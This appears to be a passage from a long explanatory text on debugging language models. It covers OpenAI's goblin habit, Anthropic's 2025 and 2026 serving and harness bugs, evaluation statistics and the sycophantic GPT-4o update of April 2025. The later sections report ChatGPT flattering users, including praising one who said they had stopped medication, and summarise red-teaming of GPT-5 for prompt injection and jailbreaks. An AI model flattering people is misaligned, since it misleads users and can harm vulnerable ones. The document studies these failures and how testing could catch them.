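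The loop can also carry a habit from one model to its successor. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality to users, but its mentions of these creatures rose again compared with GPT-5.4. The loop could explain this rise, but the reward may also have affected GPT-5.5 directly, since its training began before OpenAI had found the cause.

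The two routes could reinforce each other. Reused answers would teach the model to mention goblins in ordinary conversation, the condition under which Zhao and colleagues saw persona training spread. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much each route contributed.

### Four remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. By the arithmetic above, total mentions would have dropped by about two thirds if the former Nerdy responses had then contained goblins only as often as all the others. The remaining third came from conversations that had never used the personality. Retiring it removed the setting in which goblins were most common but did not change the released model's weights.

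Two other changes dealt with causes, but only for models trained afterwards. OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured the creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words. If the explanation is right, both changes were necessary, because a model trained without the reward could still learn the habit from its predecessor's answers. However, the filter may discard useful examples about real pigeons.

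These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI employees tested it in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to the prompt. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation. It bans mentions of a list of creatures and all other animals "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Slashdot, summarising a report by Ars Technica, adds that the ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions and is absent from those for earlier models. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* calls it a workaround. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who like the goblins. The model's weights are the same with or without the instruction, so it only masks the fault.

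Masking a fault is quick and easy, and may be enough for a stray metaphor, but it is less dependable when the fault is serious. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to accept every harmful request, then instructed it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2 per cent, while the original model, given the same instruction, accepted none.

They also tested a way to stop a habit from spreading in the first place. During fine-tuning, they penalised the model for changing its answers when it had no system prompt. The quantity to minimise is

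L = L_task + average over x of KL( f₀(· | x) ‖ f_θ(· | x) )

Here L_task is the usual loss on the training examples, x is a user's request, f₀ is the model before fine-tuning and f_θ is the model in training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two models respond in the same way. The researchers trained two small models to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", from which the habit normally spread to other prompts. The penalty cut goblins under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent in one model and from 50.5 to 6.1 per cent in the other, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. A developer could use this method without knowing in advance which habit a personality's training would produce.

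### What a controlled retraining would add

The evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured creature words is strong, because OpenAI could examine the scores directly. This reward probably also put goblins into ordinary conversations, since mentions rose in parallel with and without the Nerdy personality during training and there is no obvious alternative explanation. However, OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer. The feedback loop has the least support. The fine-tuning data contained goblins, which shows that the loop could have operated but not how much difference it made.

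In the discount function, the programmer changed one comparison and checked that the price of ten mugs moved as predicted. The equivalent here would be to train the same model again with only the suspected cause changed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) shows what such an experiment involves. The researchers trained models on programming tasks, using one of two sets of tests to determine the reward. One set let some wrong answers through. They kept the model, the tasks and the amount of computing the same, ran each version five times with different random seeds, and repeated the experiment in three families of models. One effect in the first family did not replicate cleanly in the other two, so a single pair of runs could have misled them.

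Training four versions of the model, with and without the Nerdy reward and with and without the model's reused answers, would be enough to separate the two routes by which the goblins could have spread. If the reward alone spread the habit, goblins would become more common in ordinary conversations even when the reused answers were left out. OpenAI's repair changed the reward and the data together, so even if a later model had no goblins, we couldn't tell which change had worked.

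Training a large commercial model four times, let alone with several seeds, would be too expensive to justify for a verbal tic. Researchers can test the general mechanism more cheaply on smaller models. Prime Intellect, an AI company, rewards arbitrary words such as "silver" in writing tasks, then varies the conditions to find out what strengthens or weakens the habit. Unlike OpenAI, the experimenters know the cause from the start, because they choose the word and the reward.

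## Ordinary software bugs that looked like a worse Claude

OpenAI traced the goblins to training, which had changed the model's weights. But a model's answers can also get worse when its weights haven't changed. Ordinary software routes each request to a server, assembles the text that the model receives, and picks each token from the model's probabilities. A fault in any of these steps can look like a decline in the model itself. In 2025 and again in 2026, Anthropic investigated complaints that Claude had become less capable, and both times it found mistakes in this software and its settings.

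### Three overlapping faults in August 2025

Users began complaining about Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback, so the company did not start investigating until late that month. It then found three separate faults that overlapped in time.

The earliest bug was a routing error. From 5 August, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. These requests got worse answers, for reasons Anthropic does not explain. The error affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers misrouted many more, and the share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31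 August.

The damage was more uneven than these averages show. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, while others noticed nothing, so the reports contradicted one another.

On 25 August a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips began occasionally giving a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Such a test is easy to write because a stray Thai word in an English answer is almost always a mistake.

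The remaining fault also affected the choice of tokens on TPUs, but it left no such obvious trace.

### How the most probable token went missing

Anthropic's software discards unlikely tokens before picking one at random. It uses a method called top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. The software therefore has to rank the tokens, which is awkward because Claude is too large for one chip and the probabilities are spread over several.

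In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was set to 0, even though the software should always choose that token at that setting. Engineers added a workaround for that case.

Anthropic's engineers found the cause in August 2025. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes used 32-bit numbers for a step because the chip processes them faster. Two steps could then produce different results for which token was the most probable.

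A mismatch like this could make the toy customer-service agent lose its most probable token, the one for looking up the order. That token has a probability of about 0.6370, which rounds to 0.6367 in the 16-bit format. Suppose one step finds the highest probability using 32 bits, and the next keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that high. Since 0.6367 is less than 0.6370, the second step removes the token for looking up the order.

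The compiler was working as designed, because its default settings allow the extra precision. Anthropic's engineers rewrote the sampling code to deal with the mismatch. They believed this removed the cause, so they also took out the December workaround. They released the new code in late August.

This exposed a different fault, which the workaround had been hiding. To save time, the software used an approximate top-k operation to find the k most probable tokens. The approximation is supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable of them, but at certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token.

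If the toy agent lost its most probable action, it would escalate 56 per cent of cases, ask a question in 39 per cent and deny the request in 5 per cent, up from 1.9 per cent. Nothing would crash, and each action would look like one the agent might have chosen anyway. A log of the model's input and output text would not help much, because the input would be correct and the mistake would happen between computing the probabilities and choosing the token.

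The fault also changed with things that should not have mattered, including which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic does not explain why. A likely reason is that a compiler optimises neighbouring operations together, so a debugging tool that adds an instruction to inspect a value can change how the chip computes that value and make the fault disappear.

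Once the engineers suspected the top-k operation, though, they had advantages that people debugging a language model usually lack. The operation had an exact specification, "find the k largest numbers in this list." The engineers could run it without Claude and compare the result with the right answer from an ordinary processor. They wrote a short program that reproduced the fault and sent it to the compiler's developers. They also switched to an exact top-k operation, which they found was no longer too slow.

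Anthropic confirmed the fault only in Claude Haiku 3.5. It also reversed the change for Opus 3, after noticing complaints that matched the fault, and for Sonnet 4, although its engineers could not reproduce the problem there.

### Why the evaluations missed the damage

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then releases it to a small group of users before everyone else. None of this caught the faults, partly, the company says, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A programming agent that writes one bad token may see an error message, correct the line and still pass the test, though the user has waited longer and paid for more tokens.

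Averaging also made the routing error hard to detect. When the error affected 0.8 per cent of requests, it could have lowered an average score by at most 0.8 points, even if every misrouted answer had been wrong. It would not have appeared at all in an evaluation that bypassed the public routing system. Anthropic has since committed to running evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, and it has developed some that better distinguish working versions from broken ones.

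The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often could not see the exchanges they needed to reproduce. Because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, the reports did not point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change to the servers.

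### Why the same request gets different answers

The top-k fault depended on batch size, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Models are inconsistent even without a fault, which makes a real one harder to notice.

Engineers can remove the randomness of sampling by setting the temperature to 0 or fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a fixed seed does not prevent differences in the arithmetic.

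Those differences come from rounding, as they did in the 80 answers about Richard Feynman. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab added one list of eight numbers in many different orders and got 102 different totals.

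The order of the additions depends on the size of the batch, the set of requests a server processes together. Thinking Machines Lab tested another common explanation, that a chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and so change the order of the additions. It ruled this out as the main cause by repeating a large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and getting an identical result every time. A server that received exactly the same batch again would give the same answers, but each customer controls only one request in it. *DiFR* (2025) notes that other requests in the batch can also affect which sub-networks process a token in a mixture of experts, a model that uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token.

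Differences that change a token are rare, but their effects last. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again with changing batches. The two answers to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

Routines that always add numbers in the same order have become faster since the first version. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, cut the extra time from about 60 per cent to about 34 per cent. The slowdown can still be large when only some customers need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slower routines,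 and the speed fell to 415. Their alternative generates text at full speed, then recomputes it in blocks of fixed size and goes back to the last matching token if the results differ. For more than half of the requests, it never had to go back.

Besides batch size, a server may also vary whether it reads a long prompt in one piece or several, and whether it reuses work stored from an earlier request. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and its main rival, vLLM, under such changes. On a Llama model most results matched bit for bit, but on Google's Gemma3-4B every configuration produced some mismatches. Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons. They also used automated tools to prove that the choices a server makes while running cannot affect Vosti's results. Vosti generated text faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but slower than SGLang's.

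Different types of chip may still add numbers in different orders. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes an order that depends only on the dimensions of the calculation, so that different GPUs, the processors most models run on, should get the same result.

Repeatability can be proved because "the same numbers every time" is a precise specification, unlike "a good answer". Qin and colleagues stress that a system can meet this specification and still compute the wrong numbers. A repeatable server could still have had Anthropic's top-k bug, but a prompt that failed once would have failed every time, giving engineers the reproducible failure they need to start debugging.

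### Claude Code in spring 2026

In early March 2026 Anthropic began looking into new complaints, this time mostly about Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes them to three changes. All were in the harness, so they did not affect customers who used the models directly through the API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users could change the setting back, but most kept the default, and many complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. The software had worked as intended and the tests had detected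 the loss in capability, but Anthropic had wrongly assumed that users would accept it.

The change of 26 March contained a real bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its own earlier reasoning along with each new message, so that it can see why it made earlier edits. To save time and money, the servers keep recently processed text in a cache. After a long enough break the text is no longer there, and the server has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it on every later turn as well. In simplified form, the effect was like this:

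```
if idle_minutes > 60:
    keep_only_latest_reasoning = True
send(conversation, keep_only_latest_reasoning)
```

Nothing ever sets the value back to `False`. After one long break, the model kept working, but with less and less record of the reasons for its earlier actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Because the text kept changing, it also stopped matching the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

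A log of the text sent to the model would have shown the missing reasoning, but someone first had to suspect the harness and resume an old session. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and trials by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic released a fix on 10 April. The company later asked its models to review the faulty change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

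The third change was an instruction that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt because Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. It set a limit of 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

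### How many tests a 3 per cent drop requires

Anthropic has not published the score before the drop or the number of tasks in the evaluation. To see how difficult such a drop is to detect, assume that the model passed 70 per cent of tasks without the instruction and 67 per cent with it. If each version attempts n independently chosen tasks, the number required is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

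where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real drop of this size, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. The result is

n = 7.85 × (0.2100 + 0.2211) / 0.0009 ≈ 3,760

for each version. With 500 tasks each, the chance of detecting the drop would be only about 17 per cent. A clean result from a test of that size says little about whether an instruction does harm.

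The versions can also attempt the same tasks. Tasks that both pass or both fail do not help to tell the versions apart, so the required number depends on d, the share of tasks on which they disagree:

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the difference between the pass rates. Different assumptions change the answer considerably:

| Assumption | Tasks per version |
|---|---|
| From 70 to 67 per cent, separate tasks | 3,760 |
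| From 90 to 87 per cent, separate tasks | 1,770 |
| From 70 to 67.9 per cent (a relative drop of 3 per cent), separate tasks | 7,620 |
| From 70 to 67 per cent, same tasks, disagreement on 30 per cent | 2,610 |
| From 70 to 67 per cent, same tasks, disagreement on 10 per cent | 860 |

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, studied 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. Testing both models on the same questions, rather than different ones, reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Even so, 11 of the 40 pairs were too close for the leaderboard to separate at 80 per cent power. Small differences are even harder to detect with smaller tests. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) calculates that several comparisons on 200 video questions could reliably detect only differences of at least 8 to 10 points, although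 papers in that field report gains of 1 to 5 points.

A model that samples its tokens will sometimes pass and sometimes fail the same task, and this random variation increases disagreement. Testers can average it out by running each task several times. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a test with 198 questions can detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. But more answers per question don't make up for having too few questions.

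Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the noise. Suppose a model answers a true-or-false question correctly with probability 0.6, and a change reduces this to 0.55. At temperature 0 it answers correctly both before and after the change, so the test misses the decline. A smaller fall, from 0.51 to 0.49, would turn a pass into a failure. Repeatable answers help testers trace a known fault, but can mislead them when they want to measure how often faults occur.

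The formulas also assume that the tasks are independent. Reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. On one such test, Miller found that the usual calculation understated the uncertainty by a factor of three. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

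A programming agent's test score also depends on the machine used for the test. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness on the same tasks and changed only the limits on computing resources such as memory. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks carried out through a computer's command line, was 6 points higher without limits than with the strictest ones. Under the tighter limits, some programs crashed when they briefly needed more memory, and others relied on large software packages that would not fit. Anthropic concluded that leaderboard differences below 3 points deserve scepticism unless the test set-ups match. About two months after publishing this, Anthropic relied on a 3 per cent drop in its own investigation.

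Running more evaluations increases the chance of catching a regression, but also the chance of a false alarm. If a company runs 20 independent evaluations of a harmless change, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Anthropic does not say how many evaluations were in its broader set. Finding the drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, though both might have struggled with the same few tasks. Removing one sentence from a prompt is a small change, so the company could reasonably make it on inconclusive evidence.

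### Removing one line at a time

Testers exposed the length limit through ablation, which means removing one line from the prompt, rerunning the evaluation and attributing the change in score to that line. This is like deleting a statement from a program to see what stops working. It can miss a line's effect if another part of the prompt does the same job, and switching off one component inside a model has the same weakness.

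Suppose a prompt contains "be concise" and "use at most 100 words", and either one alone is enough to lower the model's score by 3 points. Removing one leaves the score unchanged because the other still applies, so both look harmless. If the lines instead lower the score only in combination, removing either one restores all 3 points, so each looks responsible for the whole drop. Anthropic says the length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, so that line may not be solely responsible for the decline.

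To detect such interactions, researchers compare the score for a combination with the score they would expect if the separate effects simply added up:

interaction = actual score − (score with no extra instructions + sum of the separate effects)

In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested how prompt instructions interact on 164 programming problems, varying the output format, the role assigned to the model and the urgency of the request. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8 per cent of the problems with no extra instructions. Based on their separate effects, asking for JSON (a common data format), assigning the role of an expert and stressing the importance of the task should together have raised this to 85.4 per cent. The actual score was 73.2 per cent, an interaction of −12.2 points. The combination scored only slightly below the plain prompt,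 but the gains predicted from the separate effects disappeared.

All eight combinations of three instructions fell short of the prediction for GPT-4o-mini. Each calculation uses the same score for the plain prompt, so the eight results are not independent evidence. That score is also used to calculate each of the three separate effects, so an error in it counts twice. If it were 3 points too low, every interaction would look 6 points worse than it was. The pattern was weaker for the larger GPT-4o, and there was no consistent pattern for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-mini, so a prompt that interferes with one model may suit its successor.

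Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Four optional components give 16 versions, and 22 removable blocks of text would give more than four million. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a design for four components that uses only eight carefully chosen versions. It separates each component's effect from the interactions between pairs, but cannot always show which pair is interacting.

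In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) divided part of an earlier version of Claude Code's system prompt into removable blocks, removed them one at a time and in pairs, and measured how well Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the instructions. In English, removing any block made the model follow the instructions less well overall. After the prompt was automatically translated into Spanish, removing a block improved the result in most cases. For example, removing an instruction not to estimate how long work would take lowered the average score by 0.140 in English and raised it by 0.078 in Spanish, on a scale from 0 to 1.

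Wording mattered even when the meaning stayed the same. Haiku always followed a rule about saving code changes when the prompt was in English and never did when it was in Mandarin. When Mason replaced the rule's commands with a plain list of what was disabled and what was required, Haiku followed it in Mandarin every time. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 broke the rule in every language with either wording. Mason ran each of the 22 tests only three times per condition, and in some of them the model graded its own answers, so the individual figures are uncertain. The tests still suggest that ablation results from one language or model may not apply to another.

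Interactions also require more data than single effects. Measuring how two lines interact means testing the prompt with both lines, with neither, and with each one alone. All four scores add uncertainty to the result, so each version needs about twice as many trials as in a simple comparison. With separate tasks and pass rates near 70 per cent, as assumed earlier, detecting a 3-point interaction would take about 30,000 trials in total, compared with 7,520 for the effect of one line.

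Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test individual lines. For changes that might make the model less capable, it has added a waiting period and a gradual release. A gradual release tests the whole prompt on real work, including combinations nobody thought to try, but it reveals a fault only after some users have encountered it. Anthropic has also asked more of its staff to use exactly the version of Claude Code that customers have, because the internal version had helped hide the caching bug.

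## The flattering GPT-4o update that passed its tests

A gradual release catches a fault only if users' reactions reveal it. In April 2025 OpenAI tried an update to GPT-4o on a small number of ChatGPT users, and they liked it. After the full release, others complained that the model had become sycophantic, praising them and agreeing too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a more worrying exchange. A user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

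### The checks before a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes how the company tested updates at the time. Its engineers tried many small training changes separately, combined the promising ones into one model and put that model through several checks.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss | Could it block a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
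| Offline evaluations: fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, personality and general usefulness | A decline in anything the prompts cover | Faults for which nobody has written a test | OpenAI did not describe them as blocking |
| "Vibe checks": experienced staff talk to the model | Odd behaviour that nobody thought to measure | Rare faults, and how common a fault is | Not formally, but managers could act on them |
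| Safety evaluations: prompts from would-be criminals, and questions on subjects such as suicide | Dangerous help and bad advice in a crisis | Gradual harm to ordinary users | Yes, but tests of hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress |
| Red teaming: people or programs try to make the model misbehave | Failures that a fixed set of prompts would not trigger | Harms outside the testers' brief | Yes, as part of the safety checks |
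| A/B tests: some users get the new version | What users prefer and how much they use it | Harm that users enjoy or do not notice | Not formally, but good results could decide a launch |

An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so with enough users, a difference between the groups must come from the update. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

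### Red teaming in practice

In red teaming, testers can read an answer and adapt their next attempt to it, which a fixed evaluation doesn't allow. The best-documented example near the time of the GPT-4o update is the testing of GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, more than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours red teaming it.

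In one exercise, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to get help planning violent attacks. Each message went to both GPT-5's reasoning model and its predecessor, o3, and the testers did not know which model had written which answer. They often posed as authority figures or claimed to need the information for safety reasons. They rated the GPT-5 model as safer 65.1 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 63.7 to 66.5. The difference was partly due to how much detail the two models gave.

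Testers could prefer one answer even if both were dangerous, so a 65 per cent win rate does not mean that 65 per cent of answers were safe. Another exercise produced something closer to a list of bugs. Two outside groups spent two weeks on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable, and OpenAI changed some of its safeguards before the release.

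Red teams also use software to make more attempts than people could. Microsoft's team combined more than 70 experts with a program that generated almost a million hostile conversations across 18 kinds of harm. The team found GPT-5's reasoning model at least as safe as o3 in most of the critical areas. It also found that the model could improve at recognising and responding to some users in mental distress, which matched OpenAI's results from testing earlier models. A year later, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search GPT-5.6 automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training on many subjects (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

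A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but is little guide to how often ordinary users will meet it. Sycophancy, by contrast, needs no attacker, and any single flattering answer may look harmless. In any case, OpenAI reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and for products with new risks, and it expected the April update to be "fairly subtle".

### From launch to rollback

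Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update. They tested with users the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. The winner was a version called HH internally. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone disagreed. A member said HH had felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI had no evaluation of sycophancy in its release process, so the team had no score to support its objection against the good results. OpenAI says managers considered withholding the update but launched it because of positive signals from users.

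The accounts differ on how clearly the testers had identified the fault. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the fault and lacked only a way to measure it.

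OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Restoring an old version removes whatever an update added but leaves any faults the old version already had. OpenAI restored a version from late March called GG. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had included GG when he complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. A regression test that compares each version only with the previous one would miss a fault that grows a little with every update.

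### Why users approved of the fault

A model can become more flattering while its maths scores improve, so the good offline scores did not contradict the testers' unease. The A/B test result is harder to explain, because users in that test did encounter the flattery.

The update passed its A/B test partly because the test was not independent of the training. Training used a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test counted the same ratings. The model had been pushed towards answers that earn approval, so it was likely to score well on a measure of approval whether or not its answers were good.

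People also seem to like flattery even when it harms them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read about a quarrel in which most people would blame the narrator, then saw an AI answer that either took the narrator's side or did not. In the other, 800 participants were randomly assigned a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model and discussed a real quarrel of their own with it for eight rounds.

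| Effect of the sycophantic model on average ratings | Invented quarrel | Participant's own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The study measured intentions after a single session, so it does not show what people did later or whether they would tire of the praise. But an A/B test on the same participants would have favoured the sycophantic model, even though it made them less willing to apologise.

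User approval is a useful test oracle for many faults, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it is misleading for sycophancy, because the fault itself raises approval. Testing with more users would have reduced random error, as in the calculations for Claude Code's 3 per cent drop, but it would only have made OpenAI more certain of the misleading result.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Ratings from ChatGPT's buttons always come from the person who asked, who has more reason than a stranger to be pleased when the model praises their business plan.

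The share of users who return each day has a similar weakness. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT every day for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Frequent use is therefore poor evidence that a product is good for someone, though the study does not show that heavy use causes harm, because lonely or troubled people may use it more.

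The A/B test may have measured users' preferences accurately despite the public complaints. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have been a minority. OpenAI published no ratings for the critics or for other users.

### Harmless changes that add up

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory (information ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations) and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

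A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences. They start from a standard result for an idealised version of this training:

P_after(y) = P_before(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

P(y) is the probability of answer y to a given prompt, r(y) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards instead of keeping the model close to where it started. Suppose that all flattering answers to a prompt earn one reward and all frank answers another. Then

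odds of flattery after = odds before × exp(β × gap)

where the gap is the reward for flattery minus the reward for frankness.

Suppose a model flatters 20 per cent of the time before this training, and β = 5. The main reward scores frank answers 0.6 points higher than flattering ones. Two proposed changes, such as a signal from user ratings and a new set of examples, each shift this difference by 0.4 points in favour of flattery.

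| Version | Reward gap | Flattering answers after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| With either change | −0.2 | 8.4 |
| With both changes | +0.2 | 40.5 |

Either change alone adds about 7 percentage points, so a developer who added up the separate effects would expect 15.6 per cent with both. The actual figure is 40.5 per cent. The rewards add together, but the exponential turns equal increases in reward into unequal changes in behaviour. Frankness still gets a higher reward than flattery with either change alone, but flattery gets the higher reward with both, and any further training pressure then makes it more common.

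Real rewards vary from answer to answer. Shapira and colleagues show that rare flattering answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy under strong training pressure, even if frank answers earn more on average. A developer who compared only the average rewards would miss this. However, training has little to amplify if the original model gives nearly the same answer whatever the user believes. In the researchers' experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and changed the models' behaviour in every set-up.

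Training changes can't be separated the way the shop's pricing rule could, because they all act on the same weights. Testing every combination of them is even less practical than testing every combination of prompt lines, since each would need its own training run. Some influences also appear only after training. OpenAI saw cases where a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert points out that to test for this, a company would have to invent users with realistic histories, and it could never cover them all.

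However, OpenAI did test the combined model before releasing it. Separate tests of the changes had not shown how they would interact, but testing the finished model for sycophancy could still have revealed the problem.

The exact cause remains uncertain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but the company wrote in its own post only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. A model designer at OpenAI also said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. As with the goblins, OpenAI has not published results from retraining the model with one possible cause removed at a time.

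### A commercial decision as well

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage. He thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. Others asked why it gave user approval so much weight.

Georgetown Law's brief, by four former US government technologists, argues that AI companies have an incentive to make chatbots agreeable because people enjoy using them. It connects the release to the departure of many of OpenAI's safety researchers and to a Financial Times report, two weeks before the update, that the company had cut the time and resources for safety testing. The brief does not show that these cuts caused the gap in the tests. Its stronger evidence is that OpenAI had already published a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, which describes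 how its models should behave. Anthropic had also had a way to test for sycophancy since 2022.

Lambert attributes ChatGPT's flattery to an error in training and evaluation, not to a deliberate choice by OpenAI. He says the company had made its training more complex faster than it had expanded its tests, and reinforcement learning then increased whichever reward was easiest to raise. People who train model behaviour at several laboratories had told him they were not thinking at all about keeping users hooked.

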